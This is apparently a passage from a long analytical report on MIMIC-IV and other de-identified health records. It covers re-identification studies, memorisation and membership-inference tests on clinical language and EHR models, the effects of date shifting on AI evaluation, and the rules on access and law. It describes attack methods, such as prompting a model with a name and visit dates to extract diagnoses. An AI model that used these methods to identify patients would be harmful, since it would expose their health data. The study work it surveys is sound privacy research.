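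The AUC was above chance for both year and month, so scrubbed notes do retain information about the hidden date, as the earlier examples of seasonal illnesses and new drugs suggest. Beating a uniform guess is weaker evidence, because a model could do that by always choosing the busiest year, which would not raise its AUC above chance. Without the accuracy figures, it is unclear how far the predictions would narrow the date.

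The diagnosis alone carries some information about a patient's neighbourhood. BERT predicted neighbourhood with an AUC of 58.6% from the diagnosis, 78.4% from the scrubbed note and 82.8% from the original note, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from medical and everyday details that HIPAA lets a hospital keep. Identifiers that Philter missed could also have contributed, but the paper does not report how many there were. NYU Langone has several sites, so a building name or ward code left in a note might reveal the borough.

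### From six predictions to one patient

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how often an attacker could use the predictions to pick out the right patient. In the first stage, the attacker takes BERT's most likely answers for each detail and uses them to draw a candidate set from a list of patients. In the second stage, the attacker picks one member at random. The chance of success is

P(correct patient) = P(patient is in the candidate set) × 1 / (size of the candidate set)

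The attacker can accept several answers for a detail, such as the three most likely months. The set of candidates is then more likely to include the patient, but it is also larger. If accepting one month gives a 10% chance that a set of 30 includes the patient, the attacker succeeds one time in 300. If accepting three months raises that chance to 20% but enlarges the set to 90, the attacker succeeds only one time in 450.

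The researchers calculated the result for every possible number of accepted answers, 5,760 combinations in all. The best combination for an attacker gave a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about one in 294. An attacker who ignored the notes and chose the most common answers would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, so the notes raised the chance about 37-fold. These are calculated probabilities, and the researchers did not name any patients.

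Both figures depend on the length of the list. Suppose the most common answers fit a fraction *f* of the *N* people on it. The patient is in that group with probability *f*, and a random pick from its *fN* members is right with probability 1/(*fN*), so the chance of success is 1/*N* regardless of *f*. This would be 0.0006% for a list of all 170,283 patients and 0.006% for a list of the 17,000 test patients. The published 0.0091% is much closer to the second figure, so the list seems to have contained only the test patients. If it had included all patients, the candidate sets would be about ten times as large, and the 0.34% would fall to roughly 0.03%.

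For the same reason, the study's national estimate is far too high. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban Americans and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. But the six details have only 5,760 possible combinations of values. Even with perfect predictions, picking at random among people who share a combination produces an average of one correct match per combination, as in Benitez and Malin's calculation for Safe Harbor. A single national list would therefore yield at most about 5,760 correct matches. To reach 800,000, an attacker would need thousands of separate lists, each about as short as the one in the study, and would have to know which list to use for each note.

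Two assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that the attacker has about 178,000 correctly labelled notes from the same hospital, though the result for 1,000 notes suggests that far fewer would still be useful. The second is that the attacker has a complete list of patients with all six details. Jiang and colleagues suggest voter lists as a source, but these do not give the month of a hospital visit or the type of insurance. An insurer or someone with stolen billing records might have both.

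Other choices make the attack weaker than a real one could be. BERT is small by current standards, and a larger model would probably predict the details more accurately. Picking a candidate at random also makes no use of the rest of the note. An attacker with ten candidates could check which one matches a detail in it, such as training horses, or have an AI agent search the web for each. Multiplying the six success rates could make the estimate too high or too low, because predictions of income, insurance and neighbourhood may tend to be right or wrong together.

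The 0.34% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk. In *DIRI* (2024), an earlier study at Weill Cornell, another New York hospital, a language model matched 9% of notes to the right patient after the best scrubbing program had masked every identifier it detected. The two studies differed in their data, software and method of matching, so the gap has no single explanation.

An attacker using MIMIC-IV already has the patient's sex from the tables and a three-year range for the date. Predictions of the year and month could narrow that range. All of a patient's notes share one offset, so the attacker could combine predictions from every note. The New York patients had only 1.3 notes each on average, and the study treated the notes separately, so its results may understate how well a model could date the record of someone with dozens of notes.

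### Models that memorise notes

A model memorises a record if it retains details that it could not have inferred from general patterns. Memorisation is hard to test for in medicine because much of what a record contains is predictable. A model that continues "type 2 diabetes" with "metformin" has learned how doctors treat diabetes, but it may not have memorised any patient's record. A good test therefore compares the model's output for patients in the training data with its output for similar patients outside it.

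*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) found that simple methods could not meaningfully recover patients' names and conditions from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III notes, but warned that more sophisticated attacks might. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested newer models by supplying the start of a note and checking whether the model continued it word for word, though few attackers have the start of a note.

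Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, asked what attackers with more ordinary knowledge could extract. They trained the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of family practices across the United States. The notes had not been de-identified, and every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and depression.

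The researchers gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed a sensitive diagnosis. They did the same for patients outside the training data who were similar in age, sex and number of notes. The table gives the average AUC across the six diagnoses.

| What the attacker knows | AUC for patients in the training data | Difference from patients outside it |
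|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same and the name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same, the name and some medicines | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.739 | +0.223 |

The facts in the last row might appear in an appointment reminder. With them, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens (words or parts of words) copied from the patient's real notes. These generated notes drew on an average of 2.8 different real notes, even though the attacker supplied details of only one visit.

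The AUC figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of the notes for HIV and abortion. Every positive HIV diagnosis in the generated notes was correct in this test. But nearly half the test patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of patients in the training data, so even a low false-positive rate would produce many more errors among ordinary patients.

Much of the copied text was harmless. Of the memorised tokens, 36% came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. The remaining passages were more revealing. Of the passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Doctors often paste old text into new notes, and language models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated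 in their training data.

### Models of structured records

Other models learn from the tables, where each patient's history becomes a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, one such model trained on MIMIC-IV. It predicted sensitive diagnoses with an AUC of 0.55–0.62 when given only a patient's age, and 0.72–0.75 when given the first 50 codes in the record.

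Better predictions do not prove that the model has memorized any patient's data. In one case, it predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this as suspicious because the prompt had no clear sign of drinking, but heavy drinking is a known cause of falls.

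Researchers tried to separate a model's memory of individual patients from its medical knowledge by changing the patient's age in the prompt. If a prediction vanishes after a small change in age, the model may be recalling one person. In the cases they describe in detail, predictions stayed similar for people of similar age, which suggests that the model was drawing on general patterns.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested whether a model had memorised depression diagnoses by comparing patients in its training data with patients outside it. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and chose 300 people with a depression diagnosis from the training data and 300 from outside it. They then prompted the model with the shortest opening of each record that matched nobody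 else in the training data. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for the others, so the test found no sign of memorisation. The test could have missed some memorised diagnoses, since depression may appear late in a record, beyond the text the model generated.

A second test prevented the model from relying on medical knowledge. The researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained another copy of the model. Nothing about a patient predicts the label, so a model can recover it only by memorizing that patient's record.

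| Model | AUC for patients in the training data | AUC for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 228,508 patients, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| The same model at its best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The large model had retained some information about the labels, but far too little to recover a particular patient's label reliably. The overtrained model shows that the test works and that a model trained on too few patients can memorise all of them. However, each label occurred only once, and a model might retain more information about a diagnosis that staff record at every visit.

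These models also handle dates differently from models of notes. Stibbe and colleagues replaced the timestamps with codes for the time elapsed between events, so their model has no shifted date to reproduce. It could still reproduce the approximate gaps between hospital stays, and such gaps helped to single out patients in the Paris study.

### Who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, or much of it, and looks for signs that the model fits it unusually well. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried this on EHRMamba2 with 10,000 records, using up to 1,024 codes from each, and found no significant difference between records in the training data and the rest.

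Other kinds of model have proved more vulnerable. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) describes a successful attack on a classifier trained on de-identified notes. It also reports that training on synthetic notes, which GPT-3.5 wrote from key phrases in the real ones, did not solve the problem.

Synthetic records come from a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces artificial ones. No synthetic row belongs to a real patient, but a generator that copies its training data too closely can reveal who was in it. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, measured this with six generators. They trained each on half of a set of MIMIC-IV records and then measured the distance *d* from every real record to the most similar synthetic one. Records from the training half tend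 to be closer. The probability that a record was in that half is

P(member | *d*) = *m*(*d*) / (*m*(*d*) + *n*(*d*))

where *m* and *n* describe how common each distance is among members and non-members. If a distance is three times as common among members, the probability is 75%.

| Generator | Correct answers on MIMIC-IV (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| TVAE | 89.0% |
| TabDDPM | 79.5% |
| CTGAN | 75.6% |
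| ADS-GAN | 73.7% |
| Bayesian network | 68.3% |
| DPGAN | 59.4% |

DPGAN did best because it uses differential privacy, which adds randomness during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. The data mattered as much as the generator. On UK census records, TVAE was no worse than chance, so a generator that proved safe on one data set may not be safe on another.

These figures describe an audit by the data holder, who knows which records were in the training half and can calibrate the test with them. Pathak and colleagues also designed an attack that does not need this knowledge, but it makes more errors because it relies on the distances to infer which records are members. The formula assumes that half the records tested are members. If only one in ten were, the same distance would give a probability of 25% instead of 75%.

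### When the training data were already de-identified

The most successful prompts in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues used a patient's name, birth date and visit date. Records in MIMIC-IV don't include names or real dates, so those prompts would not work on a model trained on them. An attacker would have to rely on age and medical details. Ronaghi and colleagues accept that their results may overstate the risk for de-identified notes, which they did not test.

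If such a model reproduced part of a record, the text would be no more identifying than the record itself. An attacker would still need a news story or another named source to identify the patient. But anyone who can use the model could obtain the text, including people who never signed MIMIC's data use agreement. The agreement would not bind them, so the patient's privacy would depend on date shifting and scrubbing.

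The main exception is an identifier that the de-identification software missed, because a model trained on the notes could reproduce it along with the medical details around it. If staff pasted a name into 20 notes, the software has to remove it 20 times, and the model is more likely to memorise the name if several copies remain.

How much membership reveals also depends on the data set. Membership in MIMIC-IV reveals that someone went to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022, which an attacker who holds their record probably knows. If a model was trained only on HIV patients, learning that someone was in its training data reveals their diagnosis. De-identification gives little protection in either case, because the attacker starts with a known person's record and does not need a name from the model.

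Tonekaboni and colleagues judge a leak by how much the attacker had to know first. MIT News gives the example of an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Such an attacker already has much of the record, and in MIMIC-IV would also need the shifted dates. The researchers are more concerned about leaks that require knowing only a single rare diagnosis, and about patients over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC and are easier to identify.

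## What shifted dates and capped ages do to AI training and testing

Date shifting does not harm an AI model that needs only the order and spacing of events in one patient's record. Such models can predict death using data from the first day in intensive care, sepsis a few hours ahead, or a return to hospital within 30 days. For example, the model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* receives each measurement with the time since admission and no date.

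Date shifting causes problems when a task compares patients with one another or with events outside the hospital. For instance, it makes crowding impossible to study. MIMIC-IV's 546,028 hospital stays average about 100 admissions a day over the 15 real years, but only about 15 a day over the century of shifted dates. Patients whose shifted stays overlap were hardly ever in the hospital at the same time.

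Epidemics disappear for the same reason, and in the Paris data even shifts of a few weeks flattened the seasonal peaks. Weather data are useless without the real day of admission. For policy data, the year is sometimes enough, so MIMIC-IV's three-year groups can help. If a rule took effect in January 2014, a researcher can compare the 2011–2013 group with the 2014–2016 group, but if it took effect in July 2015, the later group mixes patients treated before and after the change.

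### Random splits mix old and new care

Developers usually set aside some patients at random and test the model on them. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that when the real years are hidden, the model may be trained on patients from 2012 and tested on patients from 2003. A hospital that adopts the model, however, can use it only on future patients.

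In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) compared random splits with splits by year, using the real years of care in MIMIC-III, which they obtained under a special agreement. They predicted deaths from the first 24 hours of data in 21,877 intensive care stays. With a random split, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.82. When it was trained only on years before the test year, its AUC averaged 0.76 and was 0.29 lower in the worst year than in the first.

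Most of the drop in performance came from a change in how the hospital recorded data. In 2008 it switched intensive care software, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, so a model trained on the old codes no longer received a heart rate. When the researchers merged 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical categories, the random split overstated the AUC by less than 0.02, and the largest fall in AUC shrank to 0.06.

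Researchers without the real years have looked for substitutes. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* used the software change to divide MIMIC-III into an earlier and a later half, leaving out the 11.4% of patients who appeared in both systems. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* compared weekdays with weekends because the shifted dates prevented a test over time. A weekend test can show how well a model performs with different patients and staffing, but not how its performance changes over the years.

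### A coarse test with anchor year groups

A developer can use MIMIC-IV's year groups to train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

However, the group applies to the patient's anchor year, and a stay may fall in a different year. Suppose a patient has an anchor year of 2150, a group of 2008–2010 and a first intensive care stay in 2158. That stay took place in 2016–2018. *Variable-aware representation* and *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) both assign every stay its patient's group, so they would count this stay among the earliest. Such errors make the groups look more alike and could hide some of a model's decline.

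### The MIT and STAT experiment

*AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used the year groups to study how warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, perform over time. The team, which included MIT researchers and a reporter from the health news outlet STAT, studied two commercial systems, from the companies Epic and Dascena. The companies' models are not public, so the team built imitations from the companies' published lists of inputs. Epic's list has more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders and chronic illnesses. Dascena's has only age and six vital signs.

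The data covered about 50,000 patients, each with a first intensive care stay of one to ten days. The models had to predict sepsis six hours before it began, using up to 24 hours of data. For patients without sepsis, the team chose a random time for comparison. With each list, they tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the data hour by hour. They trained the models on part of the 2008–2010 group, then tested them on the rest of that group and on three later groups.

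The table gives the average AUC of three runs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the random split, the team trained and tested separate models on patients from all years.

| Inputs and model | Random split | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, neural network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
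| Epic without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena, neural network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than guessing, yet the same design scored 0.787 on the random split, so a developer who relied on that split would have had no warning of the problem. Part of the difference may come from the random split's larger training set, since scores were higher on the random split than on the dated test even within 2008–2010.

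The network's performance collapsed mainly because the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. Nine of the inputs were chronic illnesses that the team identified from diagnosis codes, and the 2008–2010 training data contained only ICD-9 codes. After the switch, the record of a patient with diabetes no longer contained the code that the model used to identify the disease. Removing these inputs raised the network's final AUC from 0.525 to 0.671.

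Yang and colleagues call the switch a major cause of decline in the models that used Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network. Logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes.

Another cause of the decline was a change in what the models had to predict. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff order cultures and antibiotics. By 2017–2019 the hospital was taking fewer samples early in a stay, and the average recorded onset had moved from 9 hours to 12. Screening samples for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, had fallen by 86%. Some of the decline in the models therefore reflects changes in testing habits, which may have altered the sepsis labels more than the patients' illness had changed.

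Diagnosis codes cause another problem, unrelated to the year. MIMIC-IV gives them no date or time, and hospitals typically assign them at discharge, as *Variable-aware representation* notes. A model that uses them to predict an event during the stay may be using information that doctors did not yet have.

The experiment does not show how well the commercial systems themselves perform. It also leaves out retraining, which a hospital could use to limit the decline.

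### Later tests

Tests published since then suggest that models can stay accurate for years if their inputs keep the same meaning. *Variable-aware representation* tested a model that predicted deaths after the first 48 hours in intensive care without using diagnosis codes. Its AUC was 0.878 on held-out patients from the 2008–2016 groups, 0.900 on the 2017–2019 group and 0.896 on the 2020–2022 group. The same model scored only 0.809 at 205 other hospitals, so its accuracy fell at new hospitals but not in later years.

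*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used the groups to avoid testing its model on patients it had already seen. Some patients appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which could give a model an unfair advantage when developers train it on one and test it on the other, so the researchers tested only on the 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 groups. Their model, which also predicts deaths, had an AUC of 0.861 on MIMIC-III and 0.864 on the later patients.

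Vital signs have changed little on average, which may help explain these results. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection* compared the 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 groups and found mean heart rates of 84.9 and 83.9 beats a minute, which it presents as evidence that the data drift over time. The difference is statistically significant because the groups are large, but one beat a minute is unlikely to affect a model much. Mean breathing rates were almost the same in both groups, though individual rates varied less in the later one.

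Diagnosis codes remain a problem. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) predicted hospital deaths from 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were both before or both after the switch to ICD-10. The team had already merged the old and new codes into broad common chapters, but this did not solve the problem, whereas merging measurements had largely solved it for MIMIC-III. A heart rate is the same quantity whichever code it is stored under, but ICD-10 reorganised some groups of diseases and procedures.

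A database with real years allows a finer test. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with training data from 2008, peaked at 0.881 with data from 2013 and was 0.878 with data from 2017. MIMIC-IV's groups could show the overall rise, but not which year's data worked best.

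Year groups are less informative for testing language models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 250 MIMIC-IV admissions from each of four periods, to test whether models cope with changing guidelines and drugs. But the records end in 2022, and current language models train on later text. The benchmark can show whether a model does equally well on older and newer cases, but not how it will handle future changes in medicine.

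### Codes and seasons in the wrong place

Fernández-Narro and colleagues needed a single year for each admission, so they used a published method that picks one from the three-year group. The chosen year can be off by one. For example, an admission from November 2015 may be labeled 2014, so the hospital seems to have used ICD-10 codes before it adopted them. In the study, the break between the two coding systems appeared around 2014 instead of late 2015. The researchers warn that the method may also have made the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same main conclusions with the original three-year groups.

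A developer can correct some of these labels and improve the test, because an ICD-10 code at this hospital implies a discharge after the switch to ICD-10. The same code would also help an attacker date the record.

Date shifting can also hide seasonal patterns. Suppose 80 of every 100 influenza patients arrive between December and March. If the offsets ignore the season, only about 33 will appear to arrive in those months, which make up a third of the year. A model that takes the month as an input will learn that it hardly matters, and will miss the winter peak when a hospital runs it on real dates. Testing on the shifted data won't reveal the error, because the test patients' months are scrambled too.

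Misreading the date fields can also turn a chronological split into a random one. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* rightly warns that a random split mixes past and future patients and makes a model look too good. But the method it describes sorts admissions by the shifted anchor year, which puts different patients in a nearly random order. If the code follows the description, the 52,537 forecasting tasks in the test set come from much the same real years as the 167,923 in the training set.

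### Patients over 89

AI studies deal with capped ages in several ways, and each limits what a study can claim about the oldest patients.

Barros, German Mesner and colleagues (2024), in *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*, tried to exclude false ages. They were training models to estimate age from heart tracings, so a false age would have been a wrong answer in the training data. They dropped anyone who was 90 or older at any point in the record. If a woman had one tracing at 84 and another at 90, both would be removed, while a woman who died at 85 would stay in the data. The rule therefore removes some of the longest-surviving patients in their eighties as well as everyone in their nineties.

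The paper does not report how many patients the rule removed. The training, validation and test sets total 800,035 tracings, while the paper puts the whole collection at 800,000, so the exclusion either affected few tracings or did not work as described. The researchers may have looked for impossible ages. Barros and colleagues describe an extra date shift for patients over 89, which resembles MIMIC-III's method, but MIMIC-IV gives these patients a believable age of 91. The best model's average error was 8.06 years, but this figure should not be applied to people in their nineties.

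In *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018) studied whether the tone of nurses' notes helps predict death among 27,477 patients in MIMIC-III. They filled in the missing ages of patients over 89 with ages drawn at random from MIMIC-II patients over 89 of the same sex. They report that MIMIC-II gave birth dates for patients over 89 who had died, although its early user guide describes an age cap.

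The invented ages did little harm, because Waudby-Smith and colleagues used them only to describe the patients. Their models included a severity score that depends partly on age, but the score gives everyone aged 80 or older the same points. Random ages would be a poor input for a model because they have no connection with the patient's health, so the model would learn that age makes no difference after 89.

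Other researchers keep patients over 89 in the test and give them all one age. *Variable-aware representation* recoded ages that the eICU database lists as "> 89" to 90, while MIMIC-IV uses 91 in the anchor year. The one-year mismatch is trivial, but the model cannot use age to distinguish a 91-year-old from a 102-year-old.

A study that keeps these patients can report a result for everyone aged 90 or older, but that result may hide large differences within the group. Suppose a model is right for 85% of patients aged 90 to 94 and 60% of those aged 95 or older, and the younger group is four times as large. The combined figure is 80%. With capped ages, neither the developer nor a hospital considering the model could discover that it is wrong for 40% of patients aged 95 or older.

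## Access rules and the law on de-identified records

Shifting dates and capping ages remove information that researchers could use, so data holders also control who receives the records and what those people may do with them. These controls leave the data unchanged and mainly reduce the first factor in the risk equation, the probability that someone tries to identify a patient.

### How a researcher obtains MIMIC-IV

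An applicant must first become a credentialed user of PhysioNet. According to MIMIC's online guide, students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor as a reference. Applicants whose organisation does not list them on an easily found web page must also name a supervisor or colleague, and nobody may name themselves. PhysioNet asks for an institutional email address and tells applicants to remind the reference to reply promptly. These steps serve as the identity check. Applicants must also describe their research, but the description can be short. MIT (2025) told students on a machine learning course to write at least 20 words.

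Applicants must also complete "Data or Specimens Only Research", a course from the ethics training provider CITI, and then sign the data use agreement. They can then work on the data through a cloud service, which the guide recommends, or download the whole database and keep it on their own computer.

PhysioNet warned in June 2026 that staffing changes would significantly delay its review of applications. The patients have no say in who gets access to their records. Johnson and colleagues state that the hospital's ethics board approved the data sharing and waived informed consent.

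### What users promise

Under PhysioNet's licence for credentialed data, version 1.5.0, users promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data. They must keep the data secure and use them only for lawful scientific research. They may not share access with anyone, so each colleague needs a separate account. A user who finds something that might identify a person must promptly report where it is. These obligations continue after the agreement ends.

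The licence sets no penalty for breaking these promises and gives MIT no right to inspect a user's computer. It also doesn't require users to delete their copies when a project ends. It is unclear whether the licence forbids record matching, because a researcher who pairs admissions across two MIMIC releases, as Park and colleagues did, has not identified anyone.

### AI services and trained models

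PhysioNet's current rules on AI services, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), state that the data use agreement prohibits sharing access with third parties, which includes sending records to a company's model over the internet. A researcher who pastes a MIMIC discharge summary into an ordinary chatbot therefore breaks the agreement.

The same notice nevertheless gives conditions for using cloud services. The researcher must verify that the service does not retain the data, train models on them or let employees read them. These conditions are hard to reconcile with an outright ban, unless PhysioNet does not count a service that meets them as a third party with access. PhysioNet also warns that a service advertising zero retention may still keep data in logs or temporary storage, and tells researchers to avoid any service they cannot fully verify. Few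 researchers can inspect a company's servers, so running a model locally, as PhysioNet strongly recommends, is the safest course.

PhysioNet has become more cautious about the use of MIMIC data with online AI services. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with human review switched off, but its 2025 notice endorses no service.

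PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) advise researchers to treat any model or data set derived from MIMIC as sensitive and, if they share it, to do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. Models can memorise patient records, and under this rule anyone who obtained a model would have made the same promises as people who obtained the records. The guidelines apply to every derived model, including those that seem to have memorised very little. They do not mention developers who keep a model private but let the public query it.

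### What the controls do to the risk

Each control makes some kinds of misuse less likely.

| Control | Effect on the chance of an attempt | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and institutional email | Discourages people who want to hide who they are | Misuse by a genuine researcher |
| Training course | Makes careless handling less likely | Deliberate misuse |
| Ban on identifying patients | Gives honest users a clear rule and others something to lose | An attempt made in private |
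| Ban on sharing access | Limits the number of people with a copy | Theft or an accidental leak |
| Rules on AI services | Keep records off companies' servers | Retention that the researcher cannot detect |

These effects are hard to measure because PhysioNet cannot detect a user who identifies a patient on a private computer. But the controls lose most of their effect once a copy is stolen, and only the changes to the data still protect the patient. If a thief is certain to try to identify a patient, the risk in the earlier example rises from one in 1,100 to one in 11.

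The number of copies also matters. If each of *n* users has a chance *p* of losing a copy in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. Careful users keep *p* low, but when a database has many users, *p* must be very low to keep the overall probability small.

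Restricted data can be exposed through a stolen account as well as a stolen copy. Software that PhysioNet released in November 2026 lets users approve a device once and then download restricted data without entering a password again. For scheduled jobs, they can create an access token, a code used instead of signing in. Someone who stole a researcher's token could download MIMIC-IV under that researcher's name. The researcher can sign devices out, which prevents further downloads but does not recover files already taken.

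Approved users can also leak data, as a case at another database shows. In April 2026, UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, found de-identified data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank was told that nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank called this a breach of contract and suspended the institutions' access. The Next Web reports that an investigation the month before had found dozens of leaks of UK Biobank data through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

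The UK Biobank data listed for sale on Alibaba contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank had no evidence that anyone had identified a participant against their will. But it has warned that someone could identify participants who post their family history online by comparing those posts with the data, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach* (2026). Suspending an institution can deter others, but it does not show how many copies of the data exist.

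### Three legal positions

The same shifted record can have a different legal status in Europe and the United States, and even under two US rules.

| Law | Effect of de-identification |
|---|---|
| HIPAA privacy rule | Data that meet the standard leave the rule |
| US bulk-data rule | None, if the data cover enough people |
| European data protection law | Depends on whether the particular holder could realistically identify someone |

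Once data are de-identified, HIPAA no longer stops a recipient from selling them or combining them with other sources. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (2021) notes that California and a few other states have banned re-identification by law. In the same article, Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues that the recipient's promise is the only protection against it, which is slightly too strong given those laws. For most users of MIMIC-IV, though, the ban in PhysioNet's licence matters more than state law.

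### US limits on bulk transfers

The Department of Justice's bulk-data rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), has a different purpose from HIPAA. It bans or restricts certain data transfers to particular countries and to people connected with them, and it took effect on April 8, 2025. It covers large sets of health data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data*, 2025).

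The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk* (2025) sets the size threshold by kind of data, at more than 100 people for human genomes and more than 1,000 for biometric identifiers. Transfers between the same two parties count together over 12 months, so a holder cannot avoid the rule by sending a database in small pieces.

In July 2025, PhysioNet announced in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) that it now blocks access to certain data sets for users in, or affiliated with, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The notice does not list the data sets. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the same six countries lost access to NIH's controlled-access repositories on April 4, 2025. The University of Pittsburgh reports that NIH has also restricted the use of data from these repositories for generative AI models.

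These limits reduce the number of people who can lawfully obtain a copy, but they screen users by country rather than by intention, so they also exclude researchers who would have kept the agreement. Blocking internet addresses does little against someone who disguises their location, and none of these measures retrieves data downloaded before 2025.

### European law after EDPS v SRB

European law protects personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable person. The status of pseudonymised data was disputed, because the original holder can reverse the pseudonymisation but a recipient may not be able to. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this dispute in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

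The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. The SRB sent some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told the commenters that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them. The SRB challenged this finding, and a lower court upheld part of the challenge and annulled the EDPS's decision.

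The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. The court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were at the time.

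A hospital that keeps its patients' names and date offsets still holds personal data. If it gives shifted records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify the patients. This example comes from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, adopted in July 2026. If the institute only processes the records on the hospital's behalf, they remain personal data for both. Consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

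Under the draft, data are anonymous if they pass three tests: no record is unique, no one can link the data to another source, and no one can infer something specific about a person. The Paris results suggest that detailed hospital records would nearly always fail the first test. Data that fail a test can still count as anonymous if the holder shows that the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice.

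Several parts of the draft would make this hard for a European hospital that wanted to release a database like MIMIC-IV:

- The protection must work for every patient, so a few exposed people are enough to make the whole data set personal.
- A contractual ban on identification does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only supplement technical measures.
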